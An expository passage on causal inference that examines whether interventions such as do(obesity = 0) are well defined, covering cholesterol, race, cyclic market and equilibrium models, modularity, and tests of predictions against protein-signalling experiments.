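People can lose weight by eating less, exercising, having surgery or falling ill, and each affects their survival differently. Epidemiologists have therefore argued for almost two decades about whether an expression like P(death|do(obesity = 0)) means anything. Here obesity is 1 for people with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30, and 0 for everyone else.

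### The objection

In 2008, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined until somebody specifies a method of changing weight. An observational study records each person's BMI but not how the person reached it, as Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) recount in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. Hernán and Taubman concluded that such studies violate consistency, the condition that people who have X = x would have had the same outcome if somebody had set X to x.

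Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem with a man called Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains the weight by exercising less, and has a fatal heart attack at 49. In another he gains it by eating more, and has no fatal heart attack before 50. "Gaining 20 kilograms" therefore doesn't determine what happens to him. They add that specifying the method wouldn't answer the original question, because it would give the effect of the method, not of the weight. On a Harvard web page, Hernán lists the effect of obesity on mortality among questions that are often taken for granted but aren't good scientific questions.

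The objection does not require an intervention to be feasible. Hernán and Robins accept that genetic variants had well-defined effects before anyone could edit genes. They also allow some imprecision. Researchers studying running don't need to specify which way people run around the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference. How much detail is enough also depends on the outcome. If employers reject applicants because they look obese in a photograph, how the applicants gained the weight may not matter.

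Imbens (2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, raises a similar objection from economics. If the effect of changing obesity depends on the mechanism, Imbens doesn't see what do(obesity = x) means without specifying the mechanism. He also doesn't see why anyone would want to know an effect that no imaginable policy would produce. A course he taught with the statistician Donald Rubin in 1995 discussed the same problem with the effect of child poverty, which could be ended by giving poor families money or by moving the child to a richer family. The discussion led to a study of lottery winners, in which the intervention was clear.

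Suppose that half of a population exercises, and that 20% of active people and 60% of inactive people are obese. Their risks of dying within ten years are:

| | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Not obese | 5% | 9% |
| Obese | 8% | 12% |

Now suppose that nobody is obese any more. The overall risk depends on how this came about:

| Cause of the weight loss | Other effects on the risk | Overall risk of death |
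|---|---|---|
| Exercise | everyone becomes active | 5% |
| Diet | 1 point lower | 6% |
| Surgery | 1 point higher | 8% |
| Wasting illness | 20 points higher | 27% |

### Pearl's reply

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) interprets do(obesity = 0) as a virtual intervention that sets obesity and leaves everything else alone, including diet, exercise and how the body responds to fat. It does not refer to any of these methods. In the example, half the population would still be active, so the risk would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 9% = 7%. If everyone were obese, it would be 10%.

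Diet, surgery and illness also have arrows into both obesity and death. An analyst can add them to the graph and calculate P(death|do(diet)) or P(death|do(surgery)), but these are probabilities of death under interventions other than do(obesity). Similarly, Zeus's two universes show the results of do(less exercise) and do(more food), so they don't give conflicting results for a single intervention on weight.

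In a structural causal model, consistency is a theorem. If X already equals 0 for some person, replacing the equation for X with X = 0 changes no value in that person's model, so Y stays the same. Pearl argues that consistency looks like an assumption only to people who confuse being thin with the means of becoming thin.

Scientists often discuss the effects of quantities that nobody can change in isolation. The pressure of a gas changes only if its volume, temperature or amount does, but we can still ask how tyre pressure affects the ride. Pearl says that if a variable's effect had to be the same however it was changed, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce complain that under this requirement epidemiologists could no longer study high cholesterol or hypertension as causes of disease.

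The graph and the table of risks determine the 7%, so Pearl is right on the narrow point that the differences between exercise, diet, surgery and illness don't make it undefined. But the calculation assumes that obesity is a suitable variable, with one risk of death for each combination of obesity and exercise. It also doesn't answer Imbens's other question of why anyone should want to know the 7%.

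### Using an effect that nobody can produce

Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives several uses for such an effect. One is to predict the effects of interventions that people can carry out. Suppose a drug I affects death only by reducing obesity, so that the graph is I → X → Y, and suppose that the disturbances are independent. For do(i), the truncated factorisation is P(x|i) P(y|x). Since the chain has no confounding, these factors equal P(x|do(i)) and P(y|do(x)). Averaging Y then gives

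E[Y|do(i)] = ∑ P(x|do(i)) E[Y|do(x)]

where E stands for the mean and the sum runs over x. If Y is 1 for people who die and 0 for the others, its mean is the risk of death.

A short trial might find that the drug lowers the share of obese people from 40% to 25%. The predicted risks of death are

without the drug: 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 7% = 8.2%

with the drug: 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 7% = 7.75%

Exercise affects both obesity and the risk of death in this example, but the prediction is still correct because obesity raises that risk by the same 3 points in active and inactive people.

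A direct arrow I → Y breaks the formula. The second factor is then P(y|x, i), and the correct sum is

E[Y|do(i)] = ∑ P(x|do(i)) E[Y|do(x), do(i)]

If the drug also raises everyone's risk by 1 percentage point through its effect on blood pressure, the risk with the drug is 8.75%. The drug then increases deaths, even though obesity is harmful and the drug reduces it. We can't predict this from the effect of obesity alone.

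If the graph has no direct arrow from treatment to outcome, we can use a study of one treatment to predict the effect of another. Suppose an established diet lowers weight by 4 kilograms and adds 0.8 years of life, and each kilogram lost adds the same amount, 0.2 years. A new diet that lowers weight by 6 kilograms should then add 1.2 years, and we can predict this without following its participants for decades. If part of the old diet's benefit came from eating less salt, the prediction for the new diet would be wrong.

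Pearl also describes the effect of X as a limit on what any intervention can achieve through X. In the example, no treatment could get the risk below 7% through weight loss alone. Pearl concludes that if the effect of X is small, looking for better ways to control X is futile.

However, the limit applies only to the part of the benefit that comes through X, as Pearl acknowledges. The exercise programme reaches 5% because it also has benefits unrelated to weight. Pearl says in the 2018 paper that someone who knows obesity has no effect on anything important should turn away a salesman offering a drug that reduces it. That would be a mistake if the drug also prevented heart attacks in some other way.

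Second, large effects in opposite directions can average out to a small one. Suppose losing weight lowers the risk by 3 points in younger people and raises it by 3 points in an equal number of frail older people. The average effect is zero, but a programme that led only younger people to lose weight would still save lives. The chain formula doesn't cover this case because age influences both who loses weight and what happens to them afterwards, which makes the disturbances dependent.

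### Indirect tests

Nobody can check the 7% by setting obesity directly, but some findings would count against the model that produced it. For example, if two sets of variables both satisfy the back-door criterion, adjusting for either should give the same result, apart from sampling error.

Experiments on other variables can also help test the graph. Suppose a variable I affects Y only through X, and a hidden common cause influences both I and Y. An investigator can use the front-door formula to predict the effect of I from observational records, then randomise I to check the prediction. If the two results disagree, at least one assumption in the graph is wrong, and the effect of X calculated from that graph is in doubt. If they agree, the graph could still be wrong, because the agreement could be an accident.

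Pearl also argues that do(x) can be useful as a step in a derivation, even if we give it no empirical meaning of its own. For example, do(tar) is an intermediate step in deriving the front-door formula. This argument wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to know what obesity does, because the effect of obesity is the result they want to derive, not an intermediate step.

### When treating the causes of obesity matches do(x)

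Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, compare do(obesity = x) with interventions on the causes of obesity. Their example is the effect of obesity at age 20 on cancer by age 50. They divide the causes of obesity into two groups, U and W. Causes in U affect cancer only through obesity, as some genes might. Causes in W, such as diet and physical activity, also affect cancer in other ways.

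Suppose an intervention changes U so that nobody is obese at 20, and leaves W alone. People may need different changes because some are more prone to obesity than others. Etievant and Viallon prove that the cancer rate will be P(cancer|do(obesity = 0)) whichever changes to U are used. The equation for cancer contains only obesity, W and a disturbance, so U makes no difference once obesity is fixed.

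If the intervention changes W instead, it is equivalent to setting two variables:

P(cancer|do(W = w)) = P(cancer|do(obesity = 0, W = w))

Here w can differ from person to person, since each person needs enough exercise or a strict enough diet to avoid obesity. Two programmes that prevent obesity equally well can therefore lead to different cancer rates.

In the exercise example, moving everyone from inactive and obese to active and not obese lowers the risk of death from 12% to 5%. Of this 7-point reduction, 3 points come through obesity and 4 come directly from exercise. The effect of do(obesity) is therefore the part of the programme's effect that passes through obesity. This division relies on obesity adding the same risk whether or not people exercise. If obesity instead added 5 points to the risk of inactive people and 1 point to the risk of active people, its average effect would still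 be 3 points, but preventing it in people who had all become active would lower their risk by only 1 point.

Most modifiable causes of obesity probably belong in W. Etievant and Viallon therefore agree with the critics that the effect of obesity in observational data is likely to differ from the effect of a diet or exercise programme. But they point out that a trial that randomly assigns teenagers to a diet measures the effect of the diet rather than the effect of obesity, even if everyone follows the diet perfectly. To isolate the effect of obesity, investigators would have to compare people with the same diet and the same values of the other common causes, much as in an observational study.

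Imbens raises a related difficulty. If the treatment isn't specified, diet could be either a confounder or a mediator (a variable on the path from treatment to outcome). Adding dates to the variables, as Etievant and Viallon do for obesity and cancer, partly resolves this. Diet at 15 can affect obesity at 20, which can then affect diet at 25.

### Total cholesterol

For some variables, even an intervention without side effects has no single result. In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used total cholesterol as an example of what they called an ambiguous manipulation. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) explains that total cholesterol has two main components, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and treats LDL as bad for the heart and HDL as good for it.

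Suppose that these two make up the whole total, that we measure both in milligrams per decilitre, and that the risk of heart disease is

risk = 0.1 + 0.001(LDL − 100) − 0.002(HDL − 50)

A patient with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 170 and a risk of 0.12. We can raise the total to 190 in many ways:

| Change | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 50 | 170 | 0.12 |
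| Raise LDL by 20 | 140 | 50 | 190 | 0.14 |
| Raise HDL by 20 | 120 | 70 | 190 | 0.08 |
| Raise LDL by 40 and lower HDL by 20 | 160 | 30 | 190 | 0.20 |

None of these changes affects the heart except through cholesterol, so do(total = 190) has no definite effect on the risk. Pearl's reply about obesity doesn't help here. We could hold exercise fixed and change only weight, but if we hold LDL fixed and raise total cholesterol, we are just raising HDL.

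This ambiguity can make two studies disagree even if neither has confounding. Suppose in one city, people whose total is 20 higher have on average 18 more LDL and 2 more HDL. Their risk is higher by 0.018 − 0.004 = 0.014. In another city, the same difference in the total consists of 8 more LDL and 12 more HDL, and the risk is lower by 0.016. Adjusting for further variables, such as age or smoking, would not explain the disagreement. Dong recommends replacing the total with its two components.

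But dividing a variable is not always worthwhile. LDL particles also differ in size, and small ones may do more harm. If adding 1 unit of LDL raised the risk by 0.0009 for one kind of particle and by 0.0011 for another, raising LDL by 20 units would give a risk between 0.138 and 0.142. Most doctors could ignore that difference. Dong notes that broad variables are often easier to measure and can show patterns that are hard to see in more detailed ones.

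### A total and its parts in one graph

The do-operator gives a misleading answer if an analyst tries to avoid the choice by including all three quantities in the graph, with arrows from LDL and HDL to both total cholesterol and heart disease. Setting the total to 190 deletes the equation total = LDL + HDL and leaves LDL at 120 and HDL at 50. Because the total has no arrow into heart disease, the predicted risk stays at 0.12. This would be correct if a clerk had changed the number on a laboratory report, but no patient's blood can have a total of 190 when LDL and HDL add up to 170.

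The truncated factorisation assumes modularity, which means that we can replace each variable's mechanism without changing the other mechanisms. But the equation for total cholesterol is a definition, so no intervention can suspend it. We can set any two of the three quantities within their possible ranges, and those two determine the third.

Which two we choose changes what an intervention means. If we use LDL and the total, HDL equals the total minus LDL, and the risk becomes

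risk = 0.1 + 0.003 LDL − 0.002 total

This equation fits every patient exactly as well as the original. Its coefficient for LDL is three times as large, although nothing about cholesterol has changed. Raising LDL from 120 to 140 now gives a risk of 0.18 instead of 0.14, because holding the total at 170 requires HDL to fall from 50 to 30, whereas the original equation held HDL at 50.

BMI has the same weakness as total cholesterol. It can rise because a person gains fat or muscle, so even an ideal intervention that raises BMI has to add fat, muscle or both. Pearl accepts that BMI is only a rough proxy and says that obesity should ideally be treated as a set of many factors. In Pearl's thought experiment, nature increases the fat in a certain muscle by 1%, a much more specific change than making somebody obese.

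Hernán and Taubman's objection therefore combines two problems. First, exercise, diet and surgery may lead to different death rates because they affect health by routes that bypass weight. The do-operator can handle this if the graph includes those routes. Second, the methods may remove different kinds of tissue. In that case the problem is the variable itself, and investigators can't detect this from the formula. Dong makes the same distinction and argues that either problem could produce inconsistent results. If death rates still differed after investigators had accounted for every route that bypasses weight, the investigators would have reason to replace BMI with more specific measures.

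### Race, sex and other variables that nobody can set

Some statisticians reject causal claims about race or sex on the principle of "no causation without manipulation", which Paul Holland stated in 1986. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes this position and the alternative, which allows hypothetical interventions on such variables within a well-specified structural model. A common example is the moon's effect on the tides. Nobody can move the moon, but Newton's theory predicts how the tides would change if it were twice as far away.

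VanderWeele (2018) proposes a general test. A hypothetical intervention is well-defined if setting X to x, together with the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, entails a unique outcome or distribution of outcomes. An intervention on the moon passes this test if we specify that everything else stays in place. VanderWeele worries that changing a town's temperature might also require changes in wind, air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns. Pearl replies that the do-operator changes only the town's temperature and holds all of these at their current values.

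Dong considers race a harder case than obesity or cholesterol, and criticises Pearl for treating it like a biological attribute. People disagree about whether race consists of ancestry, appearance, upbringing, treatment by others or some combination. If upbringing affects earnings, a definition of race that includes upbringing gives a different effect of race on earnings from one that doesn't. More data can't settle which effect is meant, because the disagreement is about the concept.

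Researchers often ask a more specific question instead. Imbens cites an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan changed the names on job applications to make employers think that the applicants were white or African American. Changing the name has a well-defined effect on the number of replies, as making an applicant look obese in a photograph might. The experiment doesn't measure how race affected the applicants' education or experience before they applied.

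### Recent proposals

Several recent papers replace do(x) with an intervention that people could carry out. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) argues that vague exposures contribute to failed replications in medicine, because later experimenters can't tell what to reproduce. It builds on a 2024 proposal to study an "intervening variable", the part of an exposure that somebody could change. For example, investigators can't switch a patient's chronic pain on or off, but they could ask a doctor to treat the patient as if they did or didn't have it. The resulting effect is clear, but it comes from the doctor's perception of the pain rather than the pain itself.

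*Causal inference via implied interventions* (2025) proposes intervening on a variable that influences the treatment, rather than on the treatment itself. The analyst changes only that variable's equation and lets the treatment and the outcome respond as usual. For obesity, the analyst could ask what would happen if more people were offered a weight-loss programme. As with assignment in the hormone trial, the answer depends on how many people take up the offer.

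Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, keep the original treatment and ask how much a conclusion depends on the treatment having no hidden versions. Suppose a study finds that people who are not obese have a risk of death 3 percentage points lower than similar people who are obese. If the choice of weight-loss method could change the risk by at most 1 point, every method would still be beneficial. If it could change the risk by 5 points, some methods might be harmful, and a doctor couldn't tell from the study alone which to recommend.

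## Price and quantity: systems with feedback

The price of a good and the amount people buy influence each other, so their graph has a cycle. Suppose that P is the price in a small market, Q is the number of units sold each week, and

demand: Q = 100 − 2P

supply: P = 10 + 0.5Q

Both equations hold only at P = 30 and Q = 40. Now the government fixes the price at 20. If demand is the mechanism for the quantity and supply is the mechanism for the price, do(P = 20) deletes the supply equation, and the demand equation gives Q = 60. At that price, however, sellers would offer only 20 units.

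We can also write demand as P = 50 − 0.5Q and supply as Q = 2P − 20. These equations fit any market data equally as well as the first pair, but now do(P = 20) deletes the demand equation and gives Q = 20. The result depends on which equation we treat as the mechanism for the price.

In a structural causal model, the right side of each equation determines the left side, so rearranging an equation to put a different variable on the left changes its causal meaning. Not all economists read equations this way. Stephen LeRoy, quoted in Richardson and Robins's *ACE Bounds; SEMs with Equilibrium Conditions* (2014), holds that economic models use the equals sign "with its usual mathematical meaning".

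### Separating demand from supply

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) criticises textbooks for writing both equations in terms of one observed quantity. It keeps the quantity demanded, Q_D, apart from the quantity supplied, Q_S, and adds the condition that the market clears:

Q_D = 100 − 2P

Q_S = 2P − 20

Q_D = Q_S

Fixing the price at 20 suspends only the third equation. The other two give Q_D = 60 and Q_S = 20, but they don't determine how much people trade. If nobody can force sellers to sell more, buyers get 20 units. If the government sells another 40 from a stockpile, buyers get 60.

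Richardson and Robins point out that this model has no equation for how the price is set. They add merchants, who raise the price when demand exceeds supply and lower it when demand falls short. In a simplified version, the merchants change the price by 0.1 for each unit of the gap. Starting from a price of 20, a gap of 40 raises the price to 24, a gap of 24 then raises it to 26.4, and the price continues to rise towards 30. Every arrow now leads from one moment to a later one, as in the HIV example, so the graph is acyclic. A price control replaces the merchants' rule and leaves the other two rules unchanged.

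The market might never reach its equilibrium. If the merchants changed the price by 0.6 per unit instead, the price would rise from 20 to 44, fall to 10.4 and keep swinging more widely, even though the three equations above would be the same.

*Identifying Elasticities in Autocorrelated Time Series Using Causal Mechanism Graphs* (2024) avoids the cycle in a model of electricity prices by treating the whole demand and supply functions as causes of the price. Solving the two functions together gives the price, and the quantities follow from it. Imbens also treats the two functions as basic, but finds it unclear how a DAG could represent supply and demand.

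### Why the factorisation fails in a cycle

The truncated factorisation starts from a joint distribution with one factor for each variable. With the arrows X → Y and Y → X, the product would be P(x|y) P(y|x). Here is an example:

| X | Y | Joint probability | X given Y | Y given X | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
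| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Total | | 1 | | | 1.36 |

The products add up to 1.36, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing each by 1.36 would correct the total but change the factors, since X would then match Y with probability 0.94 instead of 0.8. When both factors come from the same joint distribution, the total is one if X and Y are independent and larger otherwise. If we choose the factors separately, there may be no joint distribution that has both. For example, X can't match Y 80% of the time while Y matches X only 20% of the time.

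In a DAG, at least one variable has no children. It appears only in its own factor, which sums to one over the variable's values. Removing that variable leaves a smaller DAG, and repeating the step shows that the whole product sums to one. In a cycle, every variable is also a parent in another factor, so we can't sum any of them out first.

With feedback, observed conditional probabilities also no longer describe a single mechanism. Suppose bad weather reduces the amount that sellers offer at every price by 12 units. The price rises to 33 and sales fall to 34. If a new fashion instead raises demand by 12 units at every price, the price also rises to 33, but sales rise to 46. Records of weeks with a price of 33 may therefore include sales of both 34 and 46. If the government set the price at 33 in an ordinary week, buyers would want 34 units.

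If demand and supply vary independently and to the same extent, price and sales are uncorrelated, even though the price influences both buyers and sellers. Imbens explains that economists distinguish demand from supply by observing variables that shift only one of them. If only the weather varies, each increase of 1 in the price goes with a fall of 2 in sales, which is the slope of demand.

### Deleting equations in a cyclic model

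*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) applies Pearl's definition of an intervention, unchanged, to cyclic models and solves the remaining equations simultaneously.

This works well for weights on springs, one of their examples. Suppose three identical springs join two weights in a row between walls 30 centimetres apart. At rest, each weight is halfway between its neighbours, so their positions are

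X₁ = X₂/2

X₂ = (X₁ + 30)/2

The weights rest at 10 and 20. If somebody holds the first at 16, the second settles at 23. If somebody holds the second at 24, the first settles at 12. Deleting the held weight's equation predicts both results correctly, even though each weight influences the other.

Other cyclic models have many solutions or none. The equations X = Y and Y = X hold whenever X and Y are equal, whereas X = Y + 1 and Y = X can't both hold. The linear equations X = aY + U and Y = bX + V have a unique solution for all values of the disturbances exactly when ab is not 1. In the first version of the market, ab = −2 × 0.5 = −1, so the solution is unique. For more variables, Bongers and colleagues state that a matrix of the coefficients must be invertible for the solution to be unique.

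An intervention can create a solution where none existed. Setting X to 3 in the impossible pair leaves Y = X, so Y is 3. It can also remove one, as the market with separate demand and supply shows. Richardson and Robins argued that this model doesn't fit the framework of structural equations because the price has no equation. Bongers and colleagues reply that it does fit if we allow a variable to be its own parent, and give the price the equation

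P = P + Q_D − Q_S

The market is in equilibrium only if demand equals supply. Fixing production at 20 units deletes the supply equation and raises the price to 40, at which buyers want exactly 20. But if the government fixed production at 20 and orders at 30, no price would make them equal. If it fixed both at 20, they would be equal at every price.

Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if every subset of its equations has a unique solution for its own variables, whatever values the other variables take. All acyclic models are simple, and so is the spring model. The market model is not, because its price equation alone doesn't determine the price. In a simple model, every intervention produces exactly one distribution. Researchers have extended the back-door criterion, do-calculus and the ID algorithm to a class that includes all simple models.

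The extensions replace d-separation with a stricter test called σ-separation. Suppose A and B are independent, each between 0 and 0.9, and

X = AY + U_X

Y = BX + U_Y

A and B are dependent given X and Y, although d-separation implies that they are independent. Solving the loop introduces the factor 1 − AB into the probability density of X and Y, and we can't split this factor into one part for A and another for B. Under σ-separation, conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks a path only if the path follows an arrow from that variable out of its feedback loop. Because X and Y are in the same loop, the path from A to B through them stays open. In simple models with only linear equations or only discrete variables, d-separation still works.

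### A gas under a piston

An analyst may have data only from a system that has already settled. Predicting an intervention from the graph of the settled system can give a different answer from intervening in the original system and letting it settle again. Dash discusses this problem in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (2003) and *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005).

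One of Dash's examples is a gas in a cylinder, under a piston that can move up and down. Suppose the piston's weight W is 20 newtons, the space above it is empty, and the surroundings keep the gas at a temperature T of 300 kelvin. Let F be the force of the gas on the piston in newtons and H the piston's height in centimetres. We can choose the amount of gas so that the gas law becomes F × H = T.

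1. Let the piston settle. It stops when the force of the gas equals the weight, so F = 20. The gas law then gives H = 300/20 = 15.
2. Draw the graph of the settled system. It is W → F → H ← T, with the equations F = W and H = T/F.
3. Apply do(H = 10) to this graph. This deletes H = T/F and leaves the force at 20.
4. Pin the real piston at 10 centimetres and let the gas settle. The gas law gives F = 300/10 = 30. The pins hold the piston down against the extra 10 newtons.

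The settled graph correctly predicts other interventions. Increasing the weight to 30 newtons lowers the piston to 10 centimetres, and heating the gas to 400 kelvin raises it to 20 centimetres. But the graph's prediction is wrong if a pump adjusts the amount of gas to keep the upward force at 25 newtons, whatever the height. The force then always exceeds the weight, so the piston accelerates upwards and never settles, whereas the graph predicts a height of 12 centimetres.

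The error comes from pairing the equations with the wrong variables. While the piston is moving, its height and the temperature determine the force through the gas law, and the difference between force and weight determines how the height changes. At rest, the equation of motion reduces to F = W. Because this equation no longer contains the height, it becomes the mechanism for the force in the settled graph, and the gas law becomes the mechanism for the height. Pinning the piston overrides the equation of motion, but the gas law still determines the force.

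*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) derives a causal model from the equilibrium of a system of differential equations. Kalinin (2026) explains in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* that each equilibrium equation must keep a label for the variable it belongs to. For the piston, we can write the height equation as H = H + F − W, like the price equation above, and keep F = T/H for the force. Then do(H = 10) gives the correct force of 30 newtons, and do(F = 25) has no solution, which is consistent with the piston never settling.

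Dash also simulated such systems and used a program to learn their graphs from the data. When the two procedures disagreed, the graphs learned from settled data did not correctly predict interventions. For a simulated bathtub, the program found four different equilibrium graphs as Dash varied the time step.

### Saying which variable responds

Kalinin proposes storing an equilibrium law such as F × H = T without arrows. To model an intervention, the analyst must then name both the variable it fixes and the variable the law determines in response. Fixing the height and solving for the force gives 30 newtons. In the market, with the price fixed at 20, solving for demand gives 60 and solving for supply gives 20. This makes the choice explicit, but the analyst still has to know which variable responds in the real system.

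Pearl had argued that such laws need no new notation, because a more detailed model would give every mechanism a direction. Kalinin accepts this and suggests that differential equations supply the detail.

An intervention can also push a variable towards a value without fixing it there. Suppose the price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand, 120 − 4P, and a government trader adds k(20 − P) to that rate. If k is 6, the price settles at 24. If k is 36, it settles at 21. As k grows, the settled price approaches 20, the value that do(P = 20) sets exactly. Kalinin warns that this limit may differ from the do-operator's answer unless the system remains stable under the push.

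Other recent work makes feedback less of an obstacle. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives a method for turning a linear process in discrete time into a structural causal model of its equilibrium. Under stability assumptions, the model preserves the long-run effects of interventions. Kalinin also describes work by Boeken and Mooij that extends do-calculus to the paths of randomly disturbed systems, including those with cycles, if their equations meet certain conditions for having solutions. An analyst who has seen a system only without intervention may not know whether it would stay stable after one, though, just as the piston was stable only until the pump fixed the force.

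### The dispute over modularity

In the early 2000s, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that many real systems are not modular, meaning that nobody can change their mechanisms one at a time. One of her examples is a carburettor, which mixes petrol with air for an engine. Petrol enters its chamber both from a pump and through a tube. The shape of the chamber affects both flows, so reshaping it to change one also changes the other. Engineers make one part do several jobs like this to save space and materials.

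Suppose the pump supplies 10 units of petrol and the tube supplies 20, and both amounts are proportional to the width of the chamber. If we delete the pump's equation and set its flow to 5, we predict a total of 25. But if a mechanic reduces the pump's flow to 5 by halving the width, the tube's flow also halves, to 10, and the total is 15.

LeRoy doubts modularity in economics for a different reason. In a passage that Richardson and Robins quote, LeRoy writes that we can "virtually never" delete one equation from an economic model and keep the others, because an outside influence usually affects several variables in equilibrium. That reason alone is not enough, since bad weather in the market example changed both the price and sales but altered only the supply equation.

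The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended modularity in 1999. They connected causation with manipulation and argued that if two equations represent distinct mechanisms, it must be possible in principle to disrupt one without disrupting the other, even if nobody can do it in practice. In the carburettor, a valve in the pump's supply line could reduce the pump's flow to 5 and leave the tube's flow at 20.

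Cartwright could answer that adding a valve creates a different carburettor. In the existing one, the pump contributes petrol to the mixture whether or not anyone could vary its contribution separately. Cartwright holds that modularity makes causes easier to investigate, but that causes can exist without it.

The two sides therefore have different standards for a correct causal graph. Hausman and Woodward require it to represent mechanisms that an ideal intervention could change separately, so the graph is wrong if the truncated factorisation gives the wrong result for such an intervention. Cartwright requires the graph to show what contributes to what in the system as it is. An analyst must then determine separately, from how the system works, whether one factor can be removed and the rest kept before using the truncated factorisation.

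The settled graph of the piston is wrong by Hausman and Woodward's standard because it mispredicts what happens when somebody pins the piston. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) suggest a more practical standard, under which a causal model can be good enough if it helps people choose useful actions. Someone who can only add weights or heat the gas can rely on the settled graph, but anyone planning to pin the piston needs the equation of motion.

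## Cells and laboratory devices: predictions checked against real interventions

The most direct way to test a prediction about an intervention is to carry out the intervention. Biologists can do this with chemicals that block or activate a particular protein, and engineers can build a device that lets a computer set its parts one at a time. The builders of a device know most of its causal graph, but researchers usually have to learn a cell's graph from data. A bad prediction about a cell may therefore come from a wrong graph, even if the truncated factorisation is sound.

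### How the test works

Duvenaud, Eaton and colleagues (2010), in *Causal learning without DAGs*, describe a test for any system that somebody can perturb. Applied to the truncated factorisation, it has four steps:

1. Record the system without intervening, and estimate the probability of each variable given its parents.
2. Replace the factor for the variable that the intervention targets.
3. Multiply the factors to predict the other variables.
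4. Carry out the intervention and compare the results with the prediction.

A prediction's score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the results. With natural logarithms, a result given a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one given 0.1 scores 2.30. Lower scores are better.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Suppose the graph for three proteins is A → B → C. In unperturbed cells, C is active in 80% of cells with B active and in 20% of cells with B inactive. A chemical that switches B off should therefore leave C active in 20% of cells. Instead, C is active in 36%. Each of four faults could explain this, and they differ in what else we would find:

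| Fault | A and C in unperturbed cells with the same B | A and C after the chemical switches B off | C active with a different inhibitor of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate of the 20% | independent | independent | 36% |
| Missing arrow from A to C | dependent | dependent | 36% |
| Hidden common cause of B and C | dependent | independent | 36% |
| Chemical also acts on C | independent | independent | probably 20% |

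A poor estimate is the easiest to check. If the 20% came from 5 cells out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be 36%, and measuring more unperturbed cells would show whether it is. More of these cells wouldn't help if the chemical pushed B below any level that occurs naturally, because positivity would fail.

The hidden common cause might be growth. Suppose half the cells are growing, and B is active in 90% of growing cells and 10% of the others. When B is inactive, C is active in 56% of growing cells and 16% of the others. Only one in ten unperturbed cells with B inactive is growing, so C is active in 0.1 × 56% + 0.9 × 16% = 20% of them. The chemical switches B off in all cells, half of which are growing, so C is then active in 0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 16% = 36% of them.

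In that case, A and C are dependent among unperturbed cells with the same B, because A and growth both affect B. The dependence disappears once the chemical, rather than A and growth, determines B. If instead the graph is missing an arrow from A to C, A still predicts C after the intervention.

If the unperturbed cells fit the graph and the estimates are precise, the chemical probably raised C by another route. Adding it to cells that lack B would reveal this side effect. Several faults can occur together, and then no single row of the table fits.

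### Protein signals in immune cells

Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, measured 11 signalling molecules in human T cells, a type of immune cell. Most were proteins that pass on signals by attaching phosphate groups to one another (phosphorylation). The researchers stopped the reactions 15 minutes after stimulating the cells, then measured all 11 molecules in each cell with a flow cytometer. The data set that later researchers used has 5,400 cells, 600 from each of nine conditions.

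Two of the conditions stimulated the cells in a general way, and the other seven added a chemical with a more specific target. A program then searched for a graph that fitted the data well with few arrows, by adding, removing or reversing one arrow at a time. The chemicals helped determine the arrows' directions, because if inhibiting X changes Y but inhibiting Y does not change X, X is probably upstream of Y.

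*Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* reports that the program found 17 arrows. Fifteen were well established in the biological literature, and at least one study supported each of the other two. The program missed three known arrows.

This impressive result measures how well the arrows match published biology. Testing the truncated factorisation would require comparing predicted probabilities with new measurements, and the program had already used the intervention data to find the arrows. The reference network is also uncertain. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* lists doubts about unmeasured common causes, possible feedback, how specific the chemicals were, and whether the accepted network fits the data.

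The choice of baseline also matters. In seven of the nine conditions, the cells received antibodies that activate T cells. In the other two, the cells received either PMA, which activates the protein PKC, or a chemical that activates the protein PKA, without the antibodies. Comparing either group with antibody-stimulated cells therefore changes two things at once, and a mismatch between prediction and measurement could come from the missing antibodies.

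### Activity and measured level

Some reagents change what a protein does without changing what the flow cytometer measures. For example, U0126 inhibits the protein Mek and so prevents it from activating the next protein, Erk. But the cytometer measures the phosphate groups on Mek, which upstream proteins add. Mek can therefore look active in the data while U0126 stops it from working.

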